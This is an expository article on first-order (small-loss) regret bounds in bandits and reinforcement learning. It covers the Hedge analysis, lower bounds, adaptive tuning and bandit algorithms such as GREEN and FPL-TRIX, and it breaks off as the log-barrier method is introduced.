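# First-order regret bounds in bandits and reinforcement learning

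## What is a first-order regret bound, and what does it add to a worst-case bound?

In online learning, a learner makes a series of decisions and gets feedback after each one. Its performance is usually measured by regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action or policy in hindsight. A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this difference. Classical worst-case bounds give the same guarantee for every instance of a problem and grow with the square root of T, the number of rounds. A first-order bound, or small-loss bound, replaces T with L*, the total loss of the best fixed choice. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, L* is at most T, and it is much smaller when some fixed choice works nearly all the time.

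Cesa-Bianchi, Mansour and Stoltz (2008), in *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice*, credit Freund and Schapire (1997) with the first bound of this kind, for a learner that combines the advice of several experts. Researchers have since looked for such bounds in harder problems, such as bandit problems, where the learner sees only the result of the choice it made, and reinforcement learning, where each choice also changes the situation the learner faces next.

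### Rounds, losses and feedback

The simplest version has A actions and T rounds. In round t the environment assigns a loss ℓₜ(a) between 0 and 1 to every action a. The learner picks an action aₜ, usually at random from a distribution that it has computed from past feedback, and suffers the loss ℓₜ(aₜ). After T rounds,

regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ ℓₜ(a),

and the second sum, the one with the minimum, is L*. Since the learner randomises, most theorems bound the expected value of the regret.

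Under full information, the learner sees the losses of all actions after each round. This is the setting of prediction with expert advice, where the actions are N experts and the learner chooses which one to follow. For example, a forecaster who relied on one of ten weather models today can check the accuracy of all ten tomorrow. Under bandit feedback, the learner sees only ℓₜ(aₜ). A website that shows a visitor one of ten adverts records whether the visitor clicked on that advert, but not whether they would have clicked on any of the other nine. A bandit learner therefore sometimes has to try actions that look bad to find out whether they are.

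In the adversarial regime, the environment may choose the losses arbitrarily. An "oblivious" adversary fixes the whole sequence before the first round, while a stronger one reacts to what the learner has done. In the stochastic regime, each round's losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so L* is close to T times the mean loss of the best action. A guarantee on expected regret against every adversarial sequence also holds for stochastic losses, but a guarantee for stochastic losses may not hold for adversarial ones.

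Reinforcement learning adds a state to the bandit problem. In an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), the learner plays T episodes of H steps. At each step it sees one of S states, takes one of A actions, collects a loss or reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a random next state whose distribution depends on the current state and action. A bandit is the special case with one state and one step. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or a distribution over actions, for every state and step. Its value function is the expected total that π collects from a given state to the end of the episode, and V* is the highest value that any policy reaches from the starting state. *First-Order Regret in Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines regret as the sum over episodes of V* minus the value of the policy that the learner played.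 If the losses change from episode to episode, regret compares the learner with the single policy that has the lowest expected total loss over all T episodes. *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) writes L* for that total, which can be as large as HT. Other papers rescale losses so that the total for an episode is at most 1, which changes only the powers of H in a bound.

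### The two forms side by side

For bandits the standard worst-case result belongs to an algorithm called Exp3, and Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, set a first-order result next to it. Up to constant factors the two are:

worst-case: regret ≤ √(A·T·log A)

first-order: regret ≤ √(A·L*·log A) + A·log(A·T)

The square root in the second line is the leading term, and A·log(A·T) is the lower-order term. For every learner, some adversary forces regret of order √(A·T), so no learner can improve on the first line by more than the logarithmic factor. The second line is never much worse than the first, because L* is at most T. When L* = T, its leading term equals the worst-case bound, and for large T the lower-order term is small by comparison. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues observe the same for experts, where a first-order bound can be far smaller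 than the worst-case bound and is at most a constant factor larger.

Consider a problem with A = 10 actions and T = 1,000,000 rounds, in which the best action loses L* = 1,000 times. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the worst-case regret bound √(A·T) is about 3,162, and the first-order bound √(A·L*) is 100. The learner's total loss could therefore be about 4,162 under the worst-case bound, more than four times the best action's loss. Under the first-order bound it could be at most 1,100, which is 10% more than the best action's loss.

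This comparison with L* is why a bound in T can be unsatisfying even when regret per round goes to zero. *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2019) states the aim as regret of smaller order than L*, so that the learner's total loss is (1 + o(1)) times that of the best action. A regret bound of √(A·T) guarantees this only if L* is much larger than √(A·T). Under a bound of √(A·L*), the ratio of regret to L* is at most √(A/L*), which shrinks as L* grows, whatever T is.

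The logarithms matter at this scale. With natural logarithms put back, the leading term in the example is about 152 and the lower-order term is about 161. The lower-order term remains larger until L* passes roughly 1,100. A first-order bound with a very large lower-order term may therefore be of little practical use, even if its leading term is small. If L* = 0, only the lower-order term remains, and regret grows only logarithmically in T. Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, describe first-order bounds as interpolating between a √T rate on the hardest instances and constant or logarithmic regret on noise-free ones.

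The square root of L* comes from estimation error. Suppose that the best action loses with probability α and every other action with probability α + ε. A learner that spreads T rounds evenly tries each of the A actions T/A times, so its estimate of each loss rate is off by about √(α(1 − α)·A/T). If ε is of that size, the learner cannot reliably identify the best action, and it incurs expected regret ε in most rounds. Its total regret is then about √(α(1 − α)·A·T), which for small α is about √(A·L*), because L* is about αT.

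Gerchinovitz and Lattimore turned this reasoning into a lower bound. For α up to 1/2 and not too close to zero, every bandit algorithm has expected regret of at least √(α·A·T)/27 on some loss sequence with L* ≤ αT. In the example this bound is only 3.7, so the theorem settles how regret grows but gives little information about its actual size. It rules out a better guarantee when nothing is known about the problem except L*, though a learner can still do better on a particular sequence.

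Their construction differs from the classical worst-case one only in using coin flips with bias near α as losses, instead of nearly fair ones. A first-order bound gains little when the coins are fair. If the best action loses half the time, as when a recommender system's best policy fails on half its recommendations, then L* = T/2 and √(A·L*) is about 2,236 in the example, compared with 3,162 for the worst-case bound. The constants and the lower-order term can easily cancel this 29 per cent saving.

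### Small losses and small rewards

Setting reward = 1 − loss turns any problem with losses into one with rewards. This leaves regret unchanged, because the 1 cancels in the difference, but it changes the first-order bound. If R* is the total reward of the best action, then R* = T − L*, so R* is small exactly when L* is large. Foster and Krishnamurthy give the example of online recommendation, where the reward is a click and click-through rates are typically well below 1 per cent. Even the best policy then incurs a loss in nearly every round, so a bound in L* is as weak as a worst-case bound, and the useful first-order bound has R* under the square root instead.

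With A = 10 and T = 1,000,000 as before, and again without logarithms and lower-order terms:

| Best action loses in | L* | √(A·L*) | √(A·R*) | √(A·T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of rounds | 1,000 | 100 | 3,161 | 3,162 |
| 1% of rounds | 10,000 | 316 | 3,146 | 3,162 |
| 50% of rounds | 500,000 | 2,236 | 2,236 | 3,162 |
| 99% of rounds | 990,000 | 3,146 | 316 | 3,162 |

Small rewards limit how much the learner can lose, a difference that the symmetric table does not show. If the best policy earns V* per episode in expectation, a learner that earns nothing has regret T·V*. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes this limit in its theorem for MDPs with finitely many states: up to logarithms, expected regret is at most the smaller of √(S·A·H²·T·V*) and T·V*. The theorem is uninformative until the first expression drops below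 the second, because any learner has regret at most T·V*.

In a bandit with A actions whose best action succeeds with probability p, the first-order bound after T rounds scales as √(A·T·p), while the trivial bound is T·p, the expected number of successes from always playing the best action. Ignoring constants, the two are equal at T = A/p. If the learner spreads those rounds evenly, it tries each action 1/p times and sees about one success from the best one. Before that, it has almost nothing to learn from. With ten adverts and a best click rate of 1 per cent, the bounds meet after about 1,000 visitors, by which time the learner can have lost at most about ten clicks in expectation.

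Wagenmaker and colleagues motivate the small-reward bound by noting that when the reward is in states that are hard to reach, a badly played episode loses at most V*. This alone would suggest regret of about V*·√T. The true rate, √(V*·T), is larger when V* is below 1 because rare rewards also slow learning, so the learner keeps making mistakes for longer.

A small L* does not limit regret the way a small optimal reward does, because each mistake can still add a full unit of loss. Suppose one of ten actions never loses and the other nine always do. L* is then zero, but a learner that picks at random loses about 900,000 of the million rounds, and a learner stuck on a bad action loses all of them. A small-loss bound is therefore informative in exactly the cases where a learner that fails to adapt does worst. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version for costs, with leading term √(S·A·H²·T·c*),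 where c* is the optimal policy's expected cost per episode. They note that neither the cost theorem nor the reward theorem implies the other, although the proofs are similar.

Whether the reward version or the loss version is harder to prove depends on the problem. For contextual bandits, where the learner sees some information about the situation before it acts, Foster and Krishnamurthy judge the reward version considerably easier. The standard analysis of an older algorithm, Exp4, already gives regret of order √(A·R*·log N) for N policies if one of the policies acts uniformly at random, but the algorithm must be modified to get a bound in L*. The reward version was harder in problems where only a few actions have a non-zero outcome in any round. For these problems, *Gains and Losses are Fundamentally Different in Regret Minimization* (2015) left a gap between the upper and lower bounds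 when the outcomes are gains, because there was no counterpart to the small-loss bound.

Both versions are called "first-order", so readers have to check which one a paper uses. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) call the two guarantees very different in *Eluder dimension*, and a footnote in *Online Learning with Predictable Sequences* (2012) makes the same point about an earlier bandit bound stated in terms of gains.

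### Variance, and why it usually gives a first-order bound

The loss and reward versions of the bound both depend on where the scale's zero is. Halving every loss and then adding 1/2 only halves the differences between actions, but it makes L* at least T/2, so the first-order bound no longer improves on the worst-case bound by more than a constant factor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues object to this dependence because predicting the temperature should be equally hard in Celsius and in Kelvin. For experts with losses in [0,1], they obtained regret of order √(log N·L*(T − L*)/T), which is small when L* is near 0 or near T, the two ends of the table above. *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses* (2014) recovers a symmetric bound of this kind and notes that it is useful when the losses are gains rewritten as losses.

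If α is the best action's loss rate, then L*(T − L*)/T equals Tα(1 − α), which is T times the variance of a coin flip that comes up 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise. This variance connects the quantity to second-order bounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues called a regret bound zero-order if its main term depends only on the number of rounds and the range of the payoffs, first-order if it depends on a sum of payoffs, and second-order if it depends on a sum of squared payoffs. Later authors use "second-order" more broadly, for any bound that scales with the variance or fluctuation of losses or returns.

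Variance can be small even when the mean is large. An action whose loss is exactly 0.5 in every round has L* = T/2 and zero variance. Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024) stress the same point for reinforcement learning in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*. In a nearly deterministic task, a second-order bound guarantees fast learning even if the optimal policy's loss is far from zero, whereas a first-order bound does not.

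The reverse cannot happen. If X lies between 0 and 1, then X² ≤ X, and so

Var(X) = E[X²] − (E[X])² ≤ E[X²] ≤ E[X].

The variance is at most the mean. Wang and colleagues use this to derive a first-order bound from a second-order one in a few lines. Normalise so that the total cost of an episode lies in [0,1]. Let L be the learner's expected total cost over T episodes and L* that of the optimal policy, and suppose that for some number c

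L − L* ≤ √(c·ΣVar) + c,

where ΣVar adds up the variance of the episode cost under each policy that the learner played. Each variance is at most the corresponding mean, so ΣVar ≤ L, and the right-hand side is at most √(c·L) + c. This still has the learner's own cost in it. But √(c·L) is at most (c + L)/2, by the inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, and rearranging gives L ≤ 2L* + 3c. Putting that back under the root yields

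L − L* ≤ √(2c·L*) + 3c,

a first-order bound with a slightly worse constant. The step in the middle, which trades the learner's loss for the best policy's loss, recurs in nearly every first-order proof.

The same ordering holds in prediction problems without exploration. Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, study regression on outcomes between 0 and 1 and describe a variance-dependent bound as a strict improvement on a first-order one. Their method achieves such a bound without knowing the variance beforehand.

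However, the implication holds if the second-order quantity measures the variance of the best action or of the policies the learner played, but fails if it also counts suboptimal actions. Hazan and Kale's bandit bound, which Gerchinovitz and Lattimore discuss, uses the quadratic variation, which is the sum over all rounds and actions of the squared distance between a loss and that action's average loss. Suppose one of ten actions always has loss 0, and a fair coin flip sets each loss of the other nine to 0 or 1. Then L* = 0, but the quadratic variation is about 9T/4, so a bound in terms of it is no better than the worst-case one. For the same reason, Li and colleagues state their main result for MDPs with known transitions as √(S·A) times the square root of the smallest of four quantities, none of which makes the others redundant: L*, HT − L*, a measure of how far losses stray from a fixed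 baseline, and a measure of how much they change over time.

Bandit feedback also rules out some second-order guarantees, although first-order bounds remain achievable. With full information, a regret bound that depends on the variance of the learner's own losses implies that if one expert is the best in every round, regret stays bounded however long the game lasts. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove that no bandit algorithm can match this. For each algorithm, there is a loss sequence in which the same action is the best in every round and expected regret is still at least √((A − 1)·T)/504. Bandit algorithms also cannot guarantee regret that shrinks in proportion to the range of the losses within a round.

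### Path length and gaps

Path-length bounds measure how much the losses change from one round to the next. The usual definition takes the largest change in any action's loss between rounds t − 1 and t and sums it over all rounds; a sharper one sums the squares of these changes. If the losses drift by 0.001 in each of a million rounds, the plain sum is about 1,000 and the sum of squares is about 1. In *Toward Optimal Second-Order Path-Length Guarantee for Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, Zhang (2026) proved that bandit regret can scale with the square root of A times the sum of squares, up to logarithms and additive terms, when an oblivious adversary sets the losses. This had been an open question, and previously only full-information learners had such a guarantee.

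A problem can have a small path length without a small L*, and vice versa. If all actions have losses that stay near 0.5 and change slowly, the path length is small but L* is large. If one action always has zero loss and nine others have losses of 0 or 1 set by coin flips each round, L* is 0 but the path length is close to T. Zhang calls the various adaptive guarantees for bandits generally incomparable because each exploits a different structure.

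Gap-dependent bounds apply in the stochastic setting. The gap Δ of an action is its mean loss minus the mean loss of the best action, and a typical bound sums (log T)/Δ over the suboptimal actions. In an MDP, each state-action pair has a gap, and the terms include powers of H. For fixed gaps and large T, a logarithmic bound is smaller than any bound that grows as √T. But Wagenmaker and colleagues point out that gap-dependent bounds measure the total regret needed to solve the problem completely, so they are too pessimistic over shorter time horizons.

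The expression (log T)/Δ can be very pessimistic when the gap Δ between the actions' mean losses is small. If two actions have mean losses of 0.500 and 0.501, then over a million rounds (log T)/Δ is about 13,800, although a learner that chose the wrong action every time would have an expected regret of only 1,000. The worst-case expression √(A·T) is about 1,414, which is much closer to that maximum.

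First-order ideas can also improve regret bounds that depend on the gap, which is the difference in mean loss between the best action and the next best. For contextual bandits, Wang and colleagues divide the gap by the best action's mean loss in the same context and prove a regret bound that scales with the inverse of this ratio. If the best action loses in 0.1 per cent of rounds and the next best in 0.2 per cent, the gap is only 0.001, but the ratio is 1 because the next best action loses twice as often.

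## Why can regret grow with the best action's loss when all losses are seen?

A first-order bound is easiest to prove when L* = 0. Suppose that N experts each predict daily whether it will rain, and that the learner hears their predictions before making its own. One expert is never wrong, but the learner does not know which. The halving algorithm predicts what the majority of the remaining experts predict, then discards every expert that was wrong. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining experts were also wrong and are discarded. Since the number of experts starts at N and never falls below 1, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes. With 100 experts, it makes at most six, however many rounds are played.

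If every expert is sometimes wrong, the halving algorithm eventually discards them all. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, instead reduced an expert's weight after each mistake and predicted with the weighted majority. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, analyse a version that multiplies the weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If the best expert makes L* mistakes, the learner makes at most

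(log₂ N + L*·log₂(1/β)) / log₂(2/(1 + β)).

For N = 100, L* = 50 and β = 1/2, this is 136 mistakes. As β approaches 1, the factor multiplying L* falls towards 2 but never below it.

No deterministic learner can avoid this factor of 2. Suppose one expert always predicts rain and another never does. An adversary that knows the algorithm can make its prediction wrong on each of T days, yet one of the two experts is right at least half the time. The learner then loses T and the best expert's loss L* is at most T/2, so regret is at least L*. An adversary can't force a randomised learner to be wrong every day, because it must choose the outcome without knowing the learner's random draw. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives an optimal randomised rule whose expected number of mistakes is half of an earlier, nearly optimal deterministic bound, up to negligible additive terms.

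### Exponential weights

The standard randomised algorithm is exponential weights, which Freund and Schapire called Hedge. It allows any losses between 0 and 1. Let Lₜ(i) be the total loss of expert i over the first t rounds, and let η > 0 be a learning rate. In round t, the learner follows expert i with probability

pₜ(i) = exp(−η·Lₜ₋₁(i)) / Wₜ₋₁, where Wₜ = Σᵢ exp(−η·Lₜ(i)).

A larger η moves probability away from losing experts faster. The proof compares two bounds on the final value of the sum Wₜ, called the potential.

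Every term of the sum is positive, and the best expert's term ends at exp(−ηL*), which gives the lower bound W_T ≥ exp(−ηL*).

For the upper bound, consider how much the potential shrinks in one round:

Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ pₜ(i)·exp(−η·ℓₜ(i)).

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the curve exp(−ηx) lies on or below the straight line that joins its endpoints, so exp(−ηx) ≤ 1 − (1 − exp(−η))·x. Write mₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i)·ℓₜ(i) for the learner's expected loss in round t. The ratio is then at most 1 − (1 − exp(−η))·mₜ, which is at most exp(−(1 − exp(−η))·mₜ). The potential starts at W₀ = N. Multiplying the ratios over all rounds, and writing L for the learner's expected total loss, gives

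W_T ≤ N·exp(−(1 − exp(−η))·L).

Putting the two bounds together and taking logarithms yields

L ≤ (ηL* + ln N) / (1 − exp(−η)).

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit this inequality to Littlestone and Warmuth, and its tuned form to Freund and Schapire. With η = ln(1 + √(2 ln N/L*)), the inequality becomes

L − L* ≤ √(2L*·ln N) + ln N.

The worst-case proof differs in one step. It replaces the straight line with Hoeffding's lemma, a general inequality for bounded random variables, which gives

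ln(Wₜ/Wₜ₋₁) ≤ −η·mₜ + η²/8.

The error term η²/8 is the same in every round, so over T rounds the regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8, which equals √((T/2)·ln N) for the best choice of η. The straight line instead gives an error term of at most η²·mₜ/2, because 1 − exp(−η) ≥ η − η²/2. This error is zero in any round where the learner loses nothing, so the total error grows with the learner's loss rather than with the number of rounds.

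Take N = 100 and T = 10,000. The worst-case bound is about 152 for every value of L*. The first-order bound is about 4.6 if L* = 0 and about 26 if L* = 50. The next table gives upper bounds on regret for three choices of η. The last column uses the worst-case choice, η = √(8 ln N/T) ≈ 0.061, and shows the smaller of the two bounds that apply to it.

| L* | η tuned to L* | η = 1 | η tuned to T |
|---|---|---|---|
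| 0 | 4.6 | 7.3 | 78 |
| 50 | 26 | 36 | 80 |
| 500 | 72 | 298 | 94 |
| 5,000 | 219 | 2,917 | 152 |

For L* = 50, the tuned learning rate is about 0.36, six times the worst-case choice. A learner tuned for a good expert can abandon the others after a few losses. A fixed rate of 1 works well if L* is small but very poorly if every expert loses often, because the learner overreacts to chance differences between experts.

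The last row also shows that tuning to L* can give a weaker guarantee than tuning to T. In this example, the first-order bound is smaller only while L* is below about 2,350, or roughly T/4. At L* = T, it is about twice the worst-case bound. Apart from the extra ln N, it then matches the bound √(2T·ln N) that a looser worst-case analysis gives with η = √(2 ln N/T). The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses this learning rate in its main proof and leaves the tighter analysis as an exercise.

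Subtracting the same number from every expert's loss in a round multiplies all of Hedge's weights by a common factor, so the probabilities and the regret stay the same. The bound therefore still holds if L* counts only the best expert's loss above the smallest loss in each round. For example, if one expert's loss is 0.5 and all the others' losses are 1 in every round, this adjusted L* is zero. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) measures the best decision's loss in the same way for convex losses.

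### Replacing the learner's loss with L*

The small error term in the proof depends on the learner's loss L, which is not known in advance and could be much larger than L*. Using 1 − exp(−η) ≥ η − η²/2 in Hedge's bound and rearranging gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηL/2.

If η were √(2 ln N/L), the right-hand side would be √(2L·ln N). Since L = L* + R, where R is the regret, the bound would become R ≤ √(2 ln N)·√(L* + R), which has R on both sides.

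The self-bounding step, which also turns a second-order bound into a first-order one, removes R from the right-hand side. In its general form, suppose that, for some non-negative numbers a and b,

R ≤ a·√(L* + R) + b.

If R is negative there is nothing to prove. Otherwise √(L* + R) ≤ √L* + √R and, as before, a·√R ≤ (a² + R)/2. Putting these into the assumed bound, moving R/2 to the left and doubling gives

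R ≤ 2a·√L* + a² + 2b.

The argument works because R grows faster than √R. If the learner's loss were far above L*, its regret would be about as large as its loss, but the assumed bound limits regret to about the square root of that loss.

The factor of 2 in front of a·√L* comes from bounding a·√R by (a² + R)/2. With a = √(2 ln N), b = 0, N = 100 and L* = 50, this shortcut gives a regret bound of 52. Solving the quadratic inequality for R exactly gives 26.6, close to the 26 from direct tuning. When only the rate matters, papers usually keep the larger constant.

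Applying the argument to a new problem requires showing that, up to a factor such as a, the learner's error is at most the square root of its own loss. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Bounds for Online Linear Optimisation on ℓp Balls* (Mayo, 2026) does this for linear losses with a penalty that keeps each round's error below a multiple of the learner's loss in that round. This step is harder under bandit feedback, where the learner has to estimate the losses it does not see.

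### Tuning without knowing L*

The best learning rate depends on L*, which the learner discovers only after the last round. One remedy is to guess L* and raise the guess when it proves too low. Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1995), in *How to Use Expert Advice*, worked this out for predicting a sequence of bits, where the learner announces a probability and loses the distance between it and the outcome. If the learner knows a number K that is at least L*, their algorithm has regret of at most

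√(K·ln N) + (log₂ N)/2.

Without such a number, the learner starts with a guess K and tunes the algorithm to it. If its loss since the last restart exceeds K plus the regret bound for K, every expert must have lost more than K in that period. The learner then multiplies K by about 2.6 and restarts with equal weights. For N = 100, the first guesses are about 18, 48 and 126. If L* = 50, the learner restarts at most once, because a second restart would require every expert to have lost more than 18 + 48 = 66.

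This method is usually called the doubling trick, even when the multiplier is not 2. The guesses grow geometrically, so the regret bounds for the earlier periods add up to at most a constant multiple of the last one. For N ≥ 7, the total regret is at most 4·√(L*·ln N) + 2.8·ln N. With N = 100 and L* = 50, the bound is about 74, compared with 18.5 if the learner knows L* beforehand. Part of the increase comes from resetting the weights, which discards everything the learner has learned about the experts.

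The alternative is to keep the weights and lower the learning rate gradually. Auer and Gentile, in *Adaptive and Self-Confident On-Line Learning Algorithms*, obtained a better leading constant this way than the doubling trick gives. The journal version, by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2002), is the source that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi cite for the rule

ηₜ = c·√(ln N / minᵢ Lₜ₋₁(i)),

where c is a constant. The learner replaces the unknown L* with the loss of the best expert so far. Regret is then at most 2·√(2L*·ln N) plus a constant times ln N, so not knowing L* only doubles the leading term of Hedge's bound. For N = 100 and L* = 50, the leading term is about 43.

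*How to Better Use Expert Advice* gives 2√2 ≈ 2.83 as the best corresponding constant known at the time for absolute loss. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi credit Yaroshinski, El-Yaniv and Seiden with a more careful analysis that removes the extra factor of 2 as L* grows. Not knowing L* therefore adds almost nothing to the leading term when L* is large.

A learner can also set the rate from its own loss. Mayo tunes the penalty's strength from the loss accumulated so far, which fits the self-bounding argument directly. Sakaue instead runs several learners with different fixed parameters and mixes their predictions, so the mixture performs nearly as well as the learner with the best parameter.

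Adaptive rates work here because the smallest total loss among the experts never decreases, even when a different expert takes the lead. A second-order quantity, such as the sum of squared payoffs of the best expert so far, can decrease when the lead changes. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi explain that the standard analyses of both doubling and adaptive rates then fail.

### Why no learner can do much better

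The lower bound uses the fact that the best of many random guessers beats the average by chance. Suppose that fair coin flips determine the outcomes in the first 2K rounds, and that each of N experts also guesses at random. The learner loses K on average whatever it does. Each expert also loses K on average, with a standard deviation of √(K/2), but for large N and K the best expert loses only about K − √(K·ln N). Every expert is right in all later rounds, so the learner can avoid further loss and L* stays below about K.

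Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used such random experts in 1995 to prove that worst-case regret in bit prediction is at least about √((T/2)·ln N). Their upper bound for known L* has the same leading constant. To recover the worst-case upper bound from it, they added an expert that always contradicts the first. One of the two is right at least half the time, so L* ≤ T/2. Substituting K = T/2 into √(K·ln N) then gives √((T/2)·ln N), apart from the small effect of the extra expert.

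With N = 100 and K = 50, the best random expert beats the average by about 12.5. Any learner therefore has expected regret of about 12.5 on such sequences, although L* is almost always below 50. The upper bounds of 18.5 for bit prediction and 26 for Hedge are within roughly a factor of two of the best possible. This lower bound is much tighter than the bandit lower bound of Gerchinovitz and Lattimore.

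The gap between 18.5 and 26 arises because the learner in bit prediction sees the experts' advice before it acts and can combine their predictions into one of its own, while in the general problem it knows only their past losses. Suppose that each expert's loss in each round is independently 1 with a small probability α and 0 otherwise. The total losses then have a standard deviation of about √(αT), and for large N the best expert's total loss is about √(2αT·ln N) below the average. Since L* is close to αT when αT is much larger than ln N, Hedge's leading term √(2L*·ln N) has the right constant for the general problem.

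The additive ln N is also necessary. Suppose that in each round an adversary picks one expert at random from those that have not yet lost and gives it a loss of 1. The other remaining experts get a loss of 0, and the experts that have already lost keep losing. While k experts remain, any learner loses at least 1/k in expectation, and the adversary continues until only one is left. For N = 100, the learner's expected total loss is therefore at least 1/100 + 1/99 + … + 1/2, or about 4.2. The surviving expert has lost nothing, so L* = 0, and Hedge's upper bound is then 4.6.

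## How are first-order bounds obtained when only the chosen action's loss is seen?

Hedge uses the loss of every action after each round, but a bandit learner sees only ℓₜ(aₜ). The usual substitute is the importance-weighted estimate

ℓ̂ₜ(a) = ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a) if a = aₜ, and 0 otherwise,

where pₜ(a) is the probability with which the learner plays action a in round t. Dividing by pₜ(a) makes up for the rounds in which the learner plays something else, so the average value of the estimate is exactly ℓₜ(a). The estimate can be very noisy, however. If an action has probability 0.01 and always loses 1, its estimate is 100 in about one round in a hundred and 0 in all the others.

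### Where the Hedge proof breaks

Let L̂ₜ(a) be the sum of action a's estimates over the first t rounds. Running Hedge on these sums gives, in essence, the Exp3 algorithm. The straight-line step of the Hedge proof is no longer available, because it requires losses of at most 1. The inequality exp(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2, which holds for every y ≥ 0, can replace it. The rest of the potential argument goes through and bounds expected regret by

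(ln A)/η + (η/2)·E[Σₜ Σₐ pₜ(a)·ℓ̂ₜ(a)²].

With true losses in place of estimates, the inner sum would be at most the learner's expected loss in the round. With estimates, action a contributes pₜ(a)·(ℓₜ(a)/pₜ(a))² if the learner plays it, which happens with probability pₜ(a). The probabilities cancel, and the expected contribution is ℓₜ(a)². Allen-Zhu, Bubeck and Li (2018), in *Make the Minority Great Again*, start from a bound of this form:

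regret ≤ (ln A)/η + (η/2)·E[Σₜ Σₐ ℓₜ(a)²].

The double sum counts the losses of all actions equally, including those the learner almost never plays. Suppose again that one of ten actions never loses and the other nine always do. Over a million rounds the sum is nine million, and the best choice of η gives a regret bound of about 6,440, even though L* = 0. The self-bounding step cannot improve this bound, because the learner's own loss does not appear on the right-hand side.

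Neu (2015), in *First-order regret bounds for combinatorial semi-bandits*, points out that the analyses of many bandit algorithms end in η times the sum of all actions' estimated total losses. Neu's way out is to keep these totals close together, so that for any two actions a and b

L̂_T(a) ≤ L̂_T(b) + C/η,

where C is at most logarithmic. Taking b to be the best action, the A totals add up to at most A·L̂_T(b) + A·C/η. Multiplying by η leaves η·A·L̂_T(b) plus a small constant, which is the form that a first-order bound requires. The true totals may be very far apart, so estimates with this property cannot be unbiased. They have to be too low on average for the bad actions.

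### Refusing to play improbable actions

*Hannan Consistency in On-Line Learning in Case of Unbounded Losses* (Allenberg, Auer and colleagues, 2006) gives an algorithm, GREEN, whose expected regret scales with the square root of the best expert's loss. GREEN computes exponential weights as usual, but gives probability zero to every action whose share of the total weight is below a threshold γ and scales up the other probabilities in proportion.

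A short argument explains why this keeps the estimates together. Suppose that the learner plays action a for the last time in round τ. Its share of the weight was then at least γ, so exp(−η·L̂(a)) was at least γ·exp(−η·L̂(b)) for every other action b. Taking logarithms, L̂(a) was at most ln(1/γ)/η above L̂(b). Round τ itself adds at most 1/γ, because the learner played a with probability at least γ. After that L̂(a) stays fixed, while L̂(b) can only grow. Hence

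L̂_T(a) ≤ L̂_T(b) + ln(1/γ)/η + 1/γ.

When γ = η, this is Neu's condition. If the leading actions start to incur losses, an excluded action's share rises above γ and the learner tries it again.

Thresholding has two side effects. The estimate for an excluded action is 0 whatever its true loss, so estimated totals are too low on average. This is harmless for the best action, since the proof only requires its expected estimate to be at most L*. The learner also moves probability of up to Aγ onto other actions, which costs at most a fraction Aγ of its own loss L. Altogether,

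(1 − Aγ)·L − L* ≤ (ln A)/η + (η/2)·A·(L* + ln(1/γ)/η + 1/γ).

With A = 10, L* = 1,000 and γ = η ≈ 0.0124, the inequality bounds the regret by about 455 for any number of rounds. The usual way to limit the size of the estimates is instead to play every action with probability at least γ. If the nine other actions always lose, this would add more than 100,000 to the regret over a million rounds.

GREEN's regret bound has a leading term of order √(A·L*·log A). According to Neu, two other algorithms had first-order bandit bounds by 2013, but their leading terms were larger by factors of about √A and A. Rakhlin and Sridharan proved the weakest of the three bounds because they did not know of the other two.

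### Bounded perturbations

Neu's own algorithm, FPL-TRIX, achieves the same effect with a method called follow the perturbed leader. In each round the learner draws a random number Z(a) for every action and plays the action with the smallest η·L̂(a) − Z(a). The perturbations usually come from an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit, so any action has some chance of being played. Neu cuts the distribution off at B, so an action whose estimated loss L̂(a) exceeds the lowest by more than B/η cannot be played.

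The second ingredient is a change to the estimate. FPL-TRIX divides the observed loss by pₜ(a) + γ instead of pₜ(a), so no single estimate exceeds 1/γ. This device is called implicit exploration. It makes the estimate too low on average, most of all for improbable actions. For ordinary bandits the two changes together give

L̂_T(a) ≤ L̂_T(b) + (ln A + 1 + B)/η + 1/γ,

which has the same shape as GREEN's inequality.

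If the learner knows L*, the leading term of the regret bound is 5.2·√(A·L*·(ln A + 1)), or about 945 for A = 10 and L* = 1,000. Neu also gives a version that sets the learning rate from the sum of all loss estimates so far. Its leading constant is 13 instead of 5.2, and it also satisfies a worst-case bound with T in place of L*. With A = 10, its leading term is about 2,360 for L* = 1,000, more than twice the best action's loss, and about 23,600 for L* = 100,000, or 24 per cent of that loss.

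The cut-off is convenient but not necessary. With ordinary exponential perturbations, all the draws stay below a multiple of log(A·T) with high probability, and the proof still works, though the bound gains an additive term that grows with log T. Implicit exploration remains essential to the proof.

### The log barrier

A different remedy changes the penalty and leaves the estimates unbiased. Hedge is a case of follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL), in which the learner chooses the distribution x that minimises

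Σₐ x(a)·L̂ₜ₋₁(a) + Ψ(x)/η.

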